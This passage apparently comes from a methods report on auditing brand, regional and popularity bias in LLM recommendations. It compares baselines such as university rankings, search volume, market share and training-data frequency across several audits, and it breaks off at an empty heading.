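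The shoe check uses a list of the largest footwear companies by revenue. Sales are a reasonable standard, but a company can rank high on this list by selling boots and sandals. The list also covers companies rather than brands. Brooks, which Gemini recommended in 70% of its running-shoe answers, belongs to the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway, so such a list is likely to miss it. An auditor would need sales figures for running shoes by brand.

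For electric cars, the researchers note that the Chinese company BYD sells the most worldwide, whereas each language model named Tesla in about 90% of its answers. They also cite Toyota and Hyundai as major global carmakers, but a company's size in the whole car market is a poor measure of its electric car sales. Asian companies probably do lead world sales, which supports the complaint if the world is the right market. World sales are a poorer guide for a buyer in a country where few Chinese cars are on sale. The sales figures come from an article published in November 2025, eight months after the models gave their answers.

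The hotel check is weaker. It lists two Asian competitors, Shangri-La and Mandarin Oriental, that the models could have recommended. This shows that alternatives exist, but not how often a model should name them. Both are luxury chains, so they would be poor answers to many of the questions from budget-conscious travellers.

The city check compares recommendations for weekend getaways with data on the wrong kind of trip. Nine of GPT's ten most recommended cities for a weekend getaway were American, as were all ten of Gemini's. The researchers contrast this with a list of the cities that international travellers visit most, where eight of the top ten are in Asia and two in Europe. But international arrivals include business trips and long holidays, and exclude weekend trips within the traveller's own country. A model that matched this list would mostly recommend Asian cities for a weekend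 away, even to users in Sweden.

A better baseline for these questions would be the cities the user can reach in time. By that standard, the American models do even worse for someone in Sweden, since Gemini's most frequent suggestion was Asheville, North Carolina. DeepSeek most often suggested Paris, and it recommended about 2.7 European cities for every American one. Under regional parity, this counts as a bias towards Europe, but it is the most sensible of the three results for a user in Sweden.

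### Three university rankings

For universities, Rienecker and colleagues use the ranking from QS (2024), a higher-education company. Its top ten for 2025 has four American universities, five European ones and one Asian one. The models' top tens were mostly American, which the researchers say goes well beyond real-world rankings.

Two other well-known rankings from the same year make the models look less biased. The Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU) has eight American and two British universities in its top ten (ShanghaiRanking, 2024). *Best universities in the world 2025* (Bhardwa, 2024) lists seven American and three British universities in the Times Higher Education top ten. A model with eight American universities among its ten favourites would have twice as many as QS, one more than Times Higher Education and the same number as ARWU.

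The table below uses each ranking's ratio of American to European universities as a baseline for the log ratios. This assumes that a model should recommend every university on the list equally often. The last three columns show the model's own ratio divided by the baseline, so 1 would mean no bias. These figures are also calculated from published numbers.

| Baseline | American | European | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
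|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QS top ten | 4 | 5 | 14.6 | 10.7 | 16.5 |
| Times Higher Education top ten | 7 | 3 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| ARWU top ten | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| ARWU top 100 | 38 | 31 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 10.8 |

All three models favour American universities under every ranking, but the excess is only a fifth as large under ARWU as under QS. Gemini's results varied a lot between types of consumer, and the published p-value implies that chance could explain its gap to ARWU's top ten, but could not easily explain its gap to the other two top tens.

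The length of the auditor's list matters almost as much. American universities outnumber European ones by four to one in ARWU's top ten but only by 38 to 31 in its top 100. A short list suits someone who wants the highest-ranked universities, but most applicants have little chance of getting into them, so a longer list would serve them better.

The length of the list matters even more for Asian universities. Neither ARWU nor Times Higher Education has one in its top ten, so a model that copied either top ten would recommend none. ARWU's top 100 includes 14 from China alone. An Asian university that complains about being left out therefore has a much stronger case if the baseline is ARWU's top 100 than if it is either top ten.

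The rankings disagree because they measure different things. In the QS ranking, 45% of a university's score comes from its reputation among academics and employers, 20% from citations per member of staff, and 10% from the proportions of foreign staff and students (QS, 2024). Universities have some influence on the reputation surveys, since each can suggest up to 400 people for each survey (QS, 2026). The foreign proportions tend to help small countries, where it is easier to study or work abroad. Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2025* (2024) gives this as its reason for adjusting its own international measures for population.

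ShanghaiRanking's *Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU)* (2024) mostly measures success in research. It bases 30% of the score on Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals in mathematics, and 60% on highly cited researchers and published papers. Staff prizes from as far back as the 1930s still count, at a tenth of the full weight. This helps universities with a long history of research funding, many of which are American. Teaching counts only through the prizes that former students win.

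Times Higher Education bases 30% of a university's score on research quality, which it measures through citations, and 33% on a survey of academics. Its teaching category accounts for 29.5% of the score, but about half of that comes from the same survey.

Using a single measure as the baseline can reverse the result. IREG Observatory's *Shanghai rankings show dramatic shift from the west* reports that four of the top five universities by number of papers, one of the six measures in ARWU, are Chinese, and that Harvard is the only American one. An auditor who used paper counts as the baseline would find that the models' answers greatly under-represent Chinese universities.

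Using a newer edition would not settle the disagreement, because the number of American universities in each top ten has not changed. ARWU has eight (ShanghaiRanking, 2026), Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2026* has seven, and the list in Sakshi Education's *QS World University Rankings 2027* has four.

None of the three rankings gives any weight to tuition fees, yet 23 of the 207 university questions came from the budget-conscious consumer type. Swedish students pay no tuition at Swedish universities, but a Stanford degree can cost them a great deal. Expert reviewers disagree about products too, but they usually mention the price. On the budget-conscious questions, a model could match any of the rankings perfectly and still give bad advice.

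### Which market should the baseline describe?

Most of these checks compare the models' answers with a worldwide baseline. That makes sense for running shoes, because the large brands sell almost everywhere and a European company can fairly ask how it does across all of a model's users. It makes less sense for services that people can use only where they live, where the baseline should describe the user's own country.

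A third possibility is to base the baseline on the language of the question. When nothing else is known about the user, language gives some indication of where they live, since many people who write in English are American. But a single baseline for all English-speaking users can hide poor answers to each group. Suppose that 60% of these users live in the United States and should get American brands in 80% of their recommendations, while the rest should get them in 30%. The right overall share is then 60%. A model that recommends American brands to everyone 60% of the time meets this baseline, but recommends them too rarely to users in the United States and twice as often as it should to everyone else.

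Rienecker and colleagues asked their questions from a Swedish internet address, but they did not repeat them from an American one or in Swedish. Their results therefore can't show whether the models received the user's location or adapted their answers to it. Asking the same questions from Stockholm and Chicago, and then again with the country stated, would distinguish a model that doesn't use the location from one that never received it.

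When asked about phone companies, Gemini and DeepSeek most often recommended Verizon, in 88% and 86% of their answers, and GPT recommended T-Mobile in 93%. (T-Mobile's region is debatable, because its American business has its own headquarters but its majority owner is Germany's Deutsche Telekom.) Neither company sells ordinary mobile subscriptions to households in Sweden, so neither belongs in the candidate set for a Swedish user. Their fair share is then zero whether the auditor uses equal shares, Swedish sales or network quality. When the user's location is unknown, a clarifying question can prevent this mistake.

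## Popular brands in two 2026 audits: which rivals are counted and how popularity is measured

Two audits from 2026 tested whether chat assistants favour popular brands, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Malthouse and colleagues found only "limited evidence" that models give popular brands more prominence, whereas Monaco and colleagues found that AI search engines persistently favour them. Both audits included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

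### The two designs

Malthouse and colleagues asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to name up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. The requests gave no information about the buyer. They sent each request to each model 40 times with web search off, which gave 1,200 lists.

Besides the mention rate, they calculated each brand's prominence as its mean reciprocal rank. A brand scores 1 for a list in which it comes first, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if it is missing. Its prominence is its average score over all lists. A brand that always comes second has a prominence of 0.5, and so does one that comes first in half the lists and is missing from the rest.

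They then compared prominence with salience, a score from BrandZ, the brand database of the market research company Kantar. Among cruise lines, the two most salient brands, Carnival (177) and Royal Caribbean (162), were among the most prominent. But Viking was also prominent despite a salience of only 70, and Disney Cruise Line had a prominence of just 0.015 despite a salience of 111. In the other four categories, the researchers saw little systematic relationship between the two. For drills and jackets, the models seemed to favour premium brands such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx over mass-market brands such as Black+Decker and Eddie Bauer.

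Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. The questions were in Italian and covered insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. Brands with more Google searches in Italy were mentioned significantly more often in 23 of the 24 combinations of engine, sector and search setting.

| | Malthouse and colleagues | Monaco and colleagues |
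|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5 products, no buyer details | 80 questions, with and without buyer details |
| Answers | 1,200 lists of up to five brands | 19,200 free-form answers |
| Web search | Off | Off and on |
| Popularity | Salience in surveys | Google searches for the name |
| Brands counted | Market data, plus brands named in trial runs | Brands that an engine named at least five times |
| Finding | Little relationship in four of five categories | 0.87 to 0.89 more mentions per 100 answers for ten times the searches |

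### Salience and searches

Kantar calls a brand salient if it comes to mind more quickly and easily than its competitors. According to Kantar's *Meaningful different framework*, the salience score comes from surveys. It therefore measures what people remember, and people can remember a brand for years without buying it or looking it up.

Malthouse and colleagues also collected five other measures of visibility: advertising spending, press mentions, online conversation, Wikipedia views and Google searches. All five rose with prominence. Google searches had a correlation of 0.63 with prominence and remained the strongest predictor in a model of 82 brands that included all five measures. Malthouse and colleagues therefore find a similar pattern to Monaco and colleagues when they measure popularity in roughly the same way.

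Their evidence about salience is also weaker than their evidence about searches. They report no correlation figure for salience and judge the relationship from charts in which bigger circles stand for more salient brands. BrandZ mostly covers leading brands, and an effect of popularity is harder to see when all the brands compared are fairly popular. Some of the scores are also old, such as those for drills, which date from September 2022, before any of the six models existed. But age can't fully explain the lack of a clear pattern, because the scores for jackets and cat food are from 2025 and show no clearer one.

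Search counts have a different weakness because people look up a brand for many reasons. In Monaco and colleagues' data, Zara is the better-known brand for a question about cheap perfumes, and Renault is the better-known brand for one about cheap car hire. Presumably, most people who search for Zara want clothes, and most who search for Renault don't want to hire a car. Malthouse and colleagues reduced this problem by adding the product category to each search term.

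An auditor who wants to use searches as a proxy for sales would do better with a brand's share of searches within its category than with raw search counts. *Binet presents fast, cheap, predictive Share of Search metric* (2020), published by the IPA, the British advertising trade body, defines this share as the searches for one brand divided by the searches for all brands in the category. IPA (2021) reported that it represents 83% of a brand's market share on average. That figure doesn't show that raw search counts track sales across a sector as broad as sport, where the same ranking includes treadmills and football boots.

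### Country, questions and web search

Access to the web explains little of the disagreement. In the Italian data, the slope was 0.87 with search off and 0.89 with search on, a difference with a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.07. Gemini searched in only 44% of the calls in which it could, which made its two settings more alike. But GPT-5.5 searched in 98%, and its slope hardly changed either (0.94 off and 0.86 on). Search did matter in a few cases. Without it, Perplexity's system almost never named an insurer, so its slope for insurance was 0.06, compared with 0.97 when it could search.

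The amount of detail each audit gave about the buyer can't explain their disagreement. Monaco and colleagues found a slope of 0.98 when the question came alone and 0.80 when it followed a description of a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible. Malthouse and colleagues gave no such details in their main test, so they should have found a stronger popularity bias than Monaco and colleagues did, but they found a weaker one.

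The choice of products probably matters more. With search on, Gemini's slope was 1.06 for travel and 3.25 for insurance, and Perplexity's slope for travel was only 0.31. If sectors differ this much within one audit, a set of five products could easily show a weaker pattern. The country may matter too, since Malthouse and colleagues asked in English and used American search data. Neither team questioned the models in the other's country, so nobody can separate the effects of country and products.

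### Is zero the right slope?

Monaco and colleagues treat any slope above zero as bias, which amounts to using a uniform baseline. Under a proportional baseline, a brand with ten times as many searches as another should appear ten times as often. The invented example below shows what the two baselines imply for three brands with the same total number of mentions.

| Monthly searches | Uniform baseline | Model with a slope of 0.9 | Proportional baseline |
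|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Slope | 0 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The model names the most popular brand 1.5 times as often as expected under the uniform baseline, but only about half as often as expected under the proportional baseline. A slope of 0.9 therefore suggests favouritism towards popular brands under the uniform baseline and towards obscure brands under the proportional one.

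The paper's appendix doesn't list each brand's search volume and mention rate, so the real data can't be tested brand by brand. Two published summaries allow a rough test. The calculations below are not in the paper.

In the first summary, brands in the most-searched fifth appear 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the engine, so they receive 28% to 56% of the mentions. Their share of searches is probably higher, at least 70%, because search volumes are extremely uneven. For 24 of the questions, the appendix compares the search volumes of a better-known and a less-known brand that the engines had named, and the better-known brand typically has about 240 times as many searches.

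The second summary is a slope for mention rates divided by their average, which Monaco and colleagues calculated for about 700 brands with known websites. It is 0.55, so a tenfold rise in searches goes with an increase of about half the average mention rate. If the logarithms of the search volumes follow a bell curve, the proportional baseline implies a slope of 2.3, because a curve that grows tenfold with each step rises at every point by 2.3 times its own height per step (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10). In a sample of this size, where a few very popular brands dominate the average, the expected value is probably somewhat lower, but still well above 0.55. If mentions also grow by a constant factor with each tenfold rise in searches, a slope of 0.55 means that a brand with ten times the searches appears about 1.7 times as often.

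So the engines name popular brands more often than they would if they treated all brands equally, but much less often than they would if mentions were proportional to Google searches. This doesn't settle whether the engines treat small brands fairly, because the proportional baseline also has a weakness. Someone who searches Google for a brand already has it in mind, but someone who asks an assistant which insurer to choose may want to hear about others.

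Part of the positive slope may also come from the range of products a brand sells. Monaco and colleagues calculate mention rates over all 20 questions in a sector. Nox makes padel rackets and fits only one of the sport questions, so it can hardly appear in more than 5% of the answers. Adidas sells something for about eight of them, including the ones on running shoes, gym clothes and football boots, so it could reach 40%. Adidas also gets more than 400 times as many searches as Nox, partly because it sells those other products. An engine that chose at random among suitable brands, regardless of fame, would therefore still produce a positive slope. Google had a similar advantage in the study of cloud services because it had an offering in almost every scenario. Comparing brands within each question would remove this effect.

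### What fits in a list of five

The lists in the audit by Malthouse and colleagues create another difficulty for a market-share baseline. If every list contains five different brands, no brand can have more than 20% of the places. A brand with half the market therefore gets at most 0.4 times its market share, even if it comes first in every list. Its rivals have the other half of the market but get at least 80% of the places, so as a group they look favoured. In this case, the total variation distance between shares of places and market shares is at least 30 percentage points for any model.

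*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes other limitations of fairness measures that affect any system with a fixed list length, whatever its algorithm. An auditor can avoid the 20% ceiling by asking for a single brand, or account for it by calculating how often each brand would appear in a list of five drawn at random without repeats, with each brand's chance proportional to its sales. Suppose one firm has 50% of the market and ten others have 5% each. The leader would appear in about 98% of the lists and each small firm in about 40%. Under this baseline, a model with no preference beyond market share would mention the leader about 2.4 times as often as a small firm, although the leader has ten times the sales.

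Short lists also limit how much an auditor can learn from repetition. For drills, cat food and cruises, the same five brands in each category filled nearly every list. The paper gives each of the five cruise lines a mention rate of 1. These rates must be rounded, because Disney, which is not one of the five, has a prominence of 0.015 and so must have appeared in at least four of the 240 lists. When mention rates are this close to 0 or 100%, hundreds of lists contain little more information than one. They show which five brands the models prefer and in what order, but not, for example, whether Black+Decker would have come sixth or last among drills.

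A brand's absence from such lists doesn't mean that the models lack information about it. Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean jackets did not appear in any of the lists for their categories. When Malthouse and colleagues described a buyer's needs without naming a brand, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When they used phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the descriptions of needs came from its general set of questions or were written for these two brands, which makes the 35.4% and 5.4% figures harder to interpret. The results with marketing phrases still show that the models had information about both brands and had ranked others higher when the prompt gave no details about the buyer.

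### Brands the models never name

An auditor can notice that L.L.Bean is missing from a model's answers only if it is in the candidate set. Malthouse and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should define this set independently of the models' answers. They took most of their set from BrandZ and from market-share data, some of it as old as 2017, then added brands that the models had named in trial runs. These additions make the set more complete, but they include some obscure brands only because a model recommended them, while equally obscure brands that no model named stay out. This makes popularity look less important than it is.

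Monaco and colleagues selected all their brands from the answers. A brand counted if at least one engine named it in five or more of that engine's 1,600 answers in a sector, which left 1,176 brands. Their result therefore compares how often the engines name popular and less popular brands, but doesn't cover brands that no engine names.

Leaving out brands that the engines never name can hide a large difference in the slope. Suppose ten popular brands have 100,000 monthly searches each and ten obscure brands have 1,000 each. The engines name five of the popular brands in 4% of answers each, name one obscure brand in 2%, and never name the others. Over all 20 brands, the average mention rate is 2% for popular brands and 0.2% for obscure ones, which gives a slope of 0.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in searches. If the engines named all ten popular brands in 4% of answers each, the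 slope would be 1.9. But an auditor who counted only the named brands would compare 4% with 2% in both cases and get a slope of 1.0.

The appendix to the Italian audit shows how much the selection of brands affects the slope. Using the same answers but a separate set of brands for each engine, Monaco and colleagues found that the slope with search off rose from 0.87 to 1.34. When they also raised the threshold to ten mentions, it rose to 1.61. Dropping rarely named brands raises the average mention rate, and gaps in percentage points grow with it. The slope stayed positive throughout, so its direction is more reliable than its size. The researchers could not try a threshold below five because they had search volumes only for brands that met it. Since small firms far outnumber famous ones, most of the missing brands are probably obscure, and a full list would probably show a wider relative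 gap.

Lists from outside sources can be incomplete in the opposite way. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), an audit of several industries, looked at queries for which the AI systems named no brand on its list. Usually, they had named a specialist that the list left out. An auditor who trusted the list would have reported that the systems made no recommendation, when they had recommended a small firm. The safest course is to start from an outside list, add the brands the models name, and report results for the listed and added brands separately.

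### A catalogue of 533 brands

*Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tries to count the brands missing from model answers. Its catalogue of 533 brands covers 19 sectors, includes a lot of business software, and is divided into five tiers, from category leaders to regional companies. The study uses about 37,000 answers to 215 questions, collected mainly from GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search on.

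A brand "surfaces" if it turns up anywhere in the process, including in pages the model finds but doesn't use in its answer. The second column of figures below comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort. The last column shows how often a brand that surfaced was recommended, across four configurations of the two models.

| Tier | Examples | Surfaced at least once | Surfaced per relevant query | Recommended once surfaced |
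|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce, HubSpot | 100% | 77% | 25–41% |
| Established challengers | Pipedrive, Gusto | 100% | 60% | 37–52% |
| Mid-market | Copper, Sentry | 88% | 23% | 34–40% |
| Specialists | Logz.io, Wrike | 52% | 8% | 25–36% |
| Regional companies | Pennylane, BrightPay | 48% | 3% | 13–26% |

About half of the specialists and regional companies never surfaced. Follow-up questions did little to help, at least for GPT-5.4 mini. In 750 simulated four-turn conversations, the buyer mostly asked about brands that the model had already named. However, the last column shows that once challengers had surfaced, they became recommendations more often than leaders did, and specialists did about as well as leaders with some configurations. The models therefore disfavour the market leaders under a baseline that gives every surfaced brand the same chance of a recommendation.

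The absence of half the small brands from 37,000 answers is less conclusive than it sounds. The answers are spread over 19 sectors, so only about 2,000 are relevant to each brand, and those respond to only about 11 different questions. At around four recommendations per answer, a firm with 0.1% of its market would get about eight of the 8,000 recommendations if they matched market share, so a complete absence looks suspicious even under that baseline. But if the firm suits none of the 11 questions, repeating them won't change the result.

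This applies especially to regional companies. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), a companion paper, reports that regional brands appear only when the description of the buyer mentions the brand's region. BrightPay, for example, appears for buyers in the United Kingdom and lexoffice for buyers in Germany. A payroll program that handles only British taxes is not a candidate for an American company. Jack and colleagues acknowledge this geographic effect but still include regional companies in their headline figure for invisible brands.

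Another problem is that the top two tiers come from rankings by the software review site G2 and the research firm Gartner. Models with web search often retrieve such pages, so a brand's place in the top tiers partly reflects its presence in the models' sources. Specialists come partly from lists of start-ups that the investor Y Combinator backed between 2023 and 2025, and firms that young have had little time to attract coverage. Where no list existed, the researchers had a language model draft one and then reviewed it by hand. Repeating the analysis with about 320 manually curated brands changed the percentages by no more than two points, so the drafts are unlikely to have caused the pattern.

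All four authors work for Unusual, a start-up that sells help with this problem. According to its profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, Unusual helps brands win market share by "shifting how AI models perceive their offerings". In a job advertisement, the company lists Will Jack as chief executive, Keller Maloney as his cofounder and Sarah Xu as head of go-to-market, which covers sales and marketing. The paper gives the authors' affiliation, but its limitations section doesn't mention the company's interest in the result.

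That interest matters most for the paper's advice that small brands should get into the lists and articles that models find. Unusual's services include identifying the media sources that models use in a client's industry. The paper reports no experiment in which a brand followed the advice and gained recommendations. The general pattern that better-known brands appear more often agrees with what Monaco and colleagues found at an Italian university. The claim that half of small brands are invisible depends much more on which companies are in the catalogue, and leaving out those that can't serve the buyer in question could produce a very different number.

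## Films and scholarly references: frequency in the training data

A model may mention a product often simply because people write about it a lot. Researchers can test this with the training-frequency baseline, which compares how often a model recommends a product with how often the training text mentions it. A model can repeat the imbalance in that text, enlarge it or reduce it. Much of the evidence comes from studies of film recommendations and scholarly references, where researchers can compare the models' suggestions with what people watched or cited.

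### A simple model of amplification

Suppose the training text mentions option *i* a total of *f*ᵢ times, and the model's recommendation share for it is

*s*ᵢ = *f*ᵢᵍ / Σ *f*ⱼᵍ,

where the sum runs over all options. If the exponent *g* is 1, the model repeats the imbalance in its text. It enlarges the imbalance if *g* is above 1 and reduces it if *g* is between 0 and 1. At *g* = 0 every option gets the same share, as under the uniform baseline.

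In an invented example, the text mentions a well-known item 80 times and a lesser-known one 20 times. At *g* = 2, their weights are 80² = 6,400 and 20² = 400, so the well-known item gets 6,400 of every 6,800 recommendations, or 94%.

| Exponent | Well-known item | Lesser-known item |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| *g* = 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| *g* = 1 | 80% | 20% |
| *g* = 2 | 94% | 6% |
| Always the likelier item | 100% | 0% |

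An auditor can also estimate *g* from the model's answers. If the well-known item has four times as many mentions as the other and the model recommends it 90% of the time, the ratio of recommendations is 9 to 1, so *g* = ln 9 / ln 4, or about 1.6. With many options, *g* is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of each option's share of recommendations against the logarithm of its mentions.

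No positive *g* can change the order of the options, which limits the model. Parikh's models named Nike most often but picked Brooks when asked for advice, and a single set of counts can't produce both answers.

### Where amplification comes from

One source is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer. At temperature *T*, the software raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.5 has the same effect as *g* = 2, and a temperature near zero makes the model choose the most likely candidate every time. This is exact only when the model picks the product in a single step, and many names take several. If one product gets every recommendation in a test at temperature zero, the result may be due more to the setting than to the model.

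Preference training can have the same effect. In this stage, developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters like familiar text. They write the score of an answer *y* as

*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α log *p*(*y*),

where *u* is the answer's real usefulness, *p* is its probability before preference training, and α is the strength of the taste for familiarity. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies each original probability by e^(*r*/β) and rescales. Inserting the formula for *r* gives a new probability proportional to

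*p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × e^(*u*(*y*)/β).

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so *g* = 1 + α/β. If α equals β, *g* is 2, and a model that started at 80% ends at 94%.

To test whether α is positive, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model the researchers used to measure typicality. This supports the mechanism but doesn't give *g* for any product, because β differs between models and the researchers measured the typicality of whole answers rather than brand names.

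The imbalance can grow even if raters don't favour familiar items. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the penalty for moving away from the original model carries that model's imbalance into the new one. Suppose the original model names the well-known item 80% of the time and raters, judging only on merit, prefer it in 80% of comparisons. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the two ratios of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1. The new model therefore names the item 94% of the time, whereas matching the raters' preferences would have kept it at 80%.

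The wording of the question matters too. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models mostly named a few states, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for several states with a probability for each, the average probabilities came close to the states' shares of mentions in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. The same model can therefore have a high *g* for one question and a *g* near 1 for another.

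### Films: the models against viewing histories

In 2024, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel of Amazon tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all now obsolete, in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*. They used MovieLens 10M, a collection of 10 million ratings of 10,000 films. Each model received part of a user's viewing history and recommended ten more films.

The researchers measured a film's popularity by its number of ratings. Their measure, the log popularity difference, is the average logarithm of popularity for the recommended films minus the same average for the films the user had watched. Zero means the recommendations are as popular as the films the user had watched. They used logarithms because a few blockbusters collect so many ratings that a plain average would depend mostly on them.

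The third column below gives the scores as ratios, assuming natural logarithms, which seem likely given the size of the scores. The last column shows how often the ten films included one that the researchers had held back from the user's history.

| Recommender | Log popularity difference | Popularity relative to films watched | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random films | −4.02 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 5.4% |
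| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 8.1% |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 5.7% |
| Conventional, based on similar users | 0.63 | 1.9 | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 6.7% |
| Conventional, based on similar films | 0.96 | 2.6 | 28.2% |
| Most popular films | 1.46 | 4.3 | 1.4% |

A film with 80 ratings appears in viewing histories four times as often as a film with 20. A score of zero therefore corresponds roughly to *g* = 1, with ratings in place of mentions. All four language models amplified popularity by this standard, but three did so less than either conventional system. They were also much worse at finding films the user went on to watch, partly because the conventional systems could use everyone's viewing history.

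The study can't show how the models used their training text, because it counted each film's ratings rather than its mentions in that text. A cult film may inspire more writing than a comedy with ten times as many ratings, and a model that matched its training text exactly would then recommend the cult film more often than the ratings predict. The score also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-4 to recommend niche films and avoid blockbusters, its score fell from 0.39 to −0.97 and its hit rate to 0.5%.

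Later work hasn't settled whether language models reduce popularity bias. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) still finds it in data from MovieLens and Amazon. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that ready-made language models often show less of it than conventional systems but may also amplify it.

### References: the models against human authors

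Researchers can compare the references a model suggests with those that human authors cited. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, gave GPT-4 the introductions of 166 machine learning papers with anonymised citations and asked it to suggest references. About 64% of the suggestions existed. These had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the papers' real references, and a gap remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

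This comparison comes close to a training-frequency baseline. If one paper has 80 citations and another has 20, human authors have cited the first four times as often. A model that learned from those authors and repeated what it read would do the same, so its references would have about the same citation counts as theirs. Much higher counts suggest a *g* above 1. This inference assumes that the training text mentions papers in proportion to their citations, but textbooks and blogs probably favour famous papers even more. The researchers offer training frequency only as a plausible hypothesis.

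Invented references are another problem because they have no citation count. A model probably recalls famous papers more accurately than obscure ones, so excluding invented references may make it seem to favour highly cited papers more than it does. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 10,000 papers from many fields, allowed for this. Only about 43% of GPT-4o's suggestions matched a real publication. For each paper, the researchers compared the matching suggestions with an equal number of the paper's most cited real references, and the suggestions still had more citations. More than 60% of the matching suggestions were among the top 1% most cited in their field and year, over twice the rate for the real references.

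The pattern persists in newer models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 language-technology papers and had six models, including GPT-5.1, write replacements. Depending on the model, the papers they cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those humans cited for the same purpose. The gap was much smaller when the new sentence disagreed with the cited work, and in those cases two models chose less cited papers than humans did. A single exponent therefore can't describe even one model's references. Models also don't amplify every human imbalance. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier research in which models' references showed weaker gender, ethnicity and country biases than human ones.

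### Counting mentions in open training text

A direct test requires the training text, which is available for a few models such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. The text is too long to search from start to finish for every name. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a program that sorts every position in the text by the words that start there. All occurrences of "Brooks running shoes" are then next to each other in the sorted list, and the program can count them by finding the first and the last. On one large collection, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

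Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used the program on the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train two OLMo models. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They also asked the models which of two names was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. For the larger model, the ranking's correlation with the number of mentions averaged 0.80 and was 0.72 for products.

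These correlations leave *g* unknown because they compare only the order of the names. The well-known item comes first whether it gets 67%, 80% or 94% of the recommendations. The researchers also chose the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned names of each type, which makes a high overall correlation easier to reach. They asked about popularity, but a recommendation may depend on other things. Finding *g* for running shoes would require counting each brand's mentions and comparing that count with the brand's share of recommendations.

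The counts themselves can go wrong in several ways:

- **Ambiguous names.** "Apple" and "Shell" are ordinary words. Mozafari and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, but dropping "Apple" would lose most mentions of the company. An auditor can instead count a name only when it appears near a phrase such as "laptop". *Counting Clues* (2025), which did this for medical diagnoses, had to combine several spellings of each term, because capital letters and spaces change the count, and could search for pairs only within 1,000 tokens.
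- **Negative mentions.** In the papers that Liu and colleagues studied, 19% of human citations contrasted the cited work with the authors' own or disagreed with it. A plain count treats them as endorsements.
- **Duplicates.** A press release copied to 500 websites adds 500 mentions, although it is only one text. If the developer removed copies before training, an auditor has to count in the cleaned version.
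- **Unknown weighting.** A model may read some sources several times, and text from late in training may affect it more. Mozafari and colleagues added up the text from three stages of training. A total of this kind doesn't show how much each mention influenced the model.

Such errors can change the verdict. Suppose that 30 of the well-known item's 80 mentions are complaints. Excluding them lowers the ratio of mentions from 4:1 to 2.5:1. A model that gives the item 80% of its recommendations has a *g* of 1 if complaints are counted and about 1.5 if they are excluded.

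### Closed models

Auditors can't measure frequency in the training data for models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, because the developers don't publish the training text or how they weighted it. Auditors instead use substitutes such as Wikipedia page views, citation counts, open text collections or search interest, which correlated with brand prominence in the 2026 audits. Cloud market share is a less direct substitute because it measures spending rather than how much is written about each provider.

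Page views are a good substitute for mention counts when comparing famous names with obscure ones, but a poor one when comparing obscure names with each other. In the OLMo data, the average correlation between page views and mentions was 0.76 overall and 0.10 among the least mentioned names (0.27 for the least mentioned products). A small brand that complains of neglect is probably in the least mentioned group, so its page views would be a poor guide to how often the training data mentions it.

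### Does frequency excuse the pattern?

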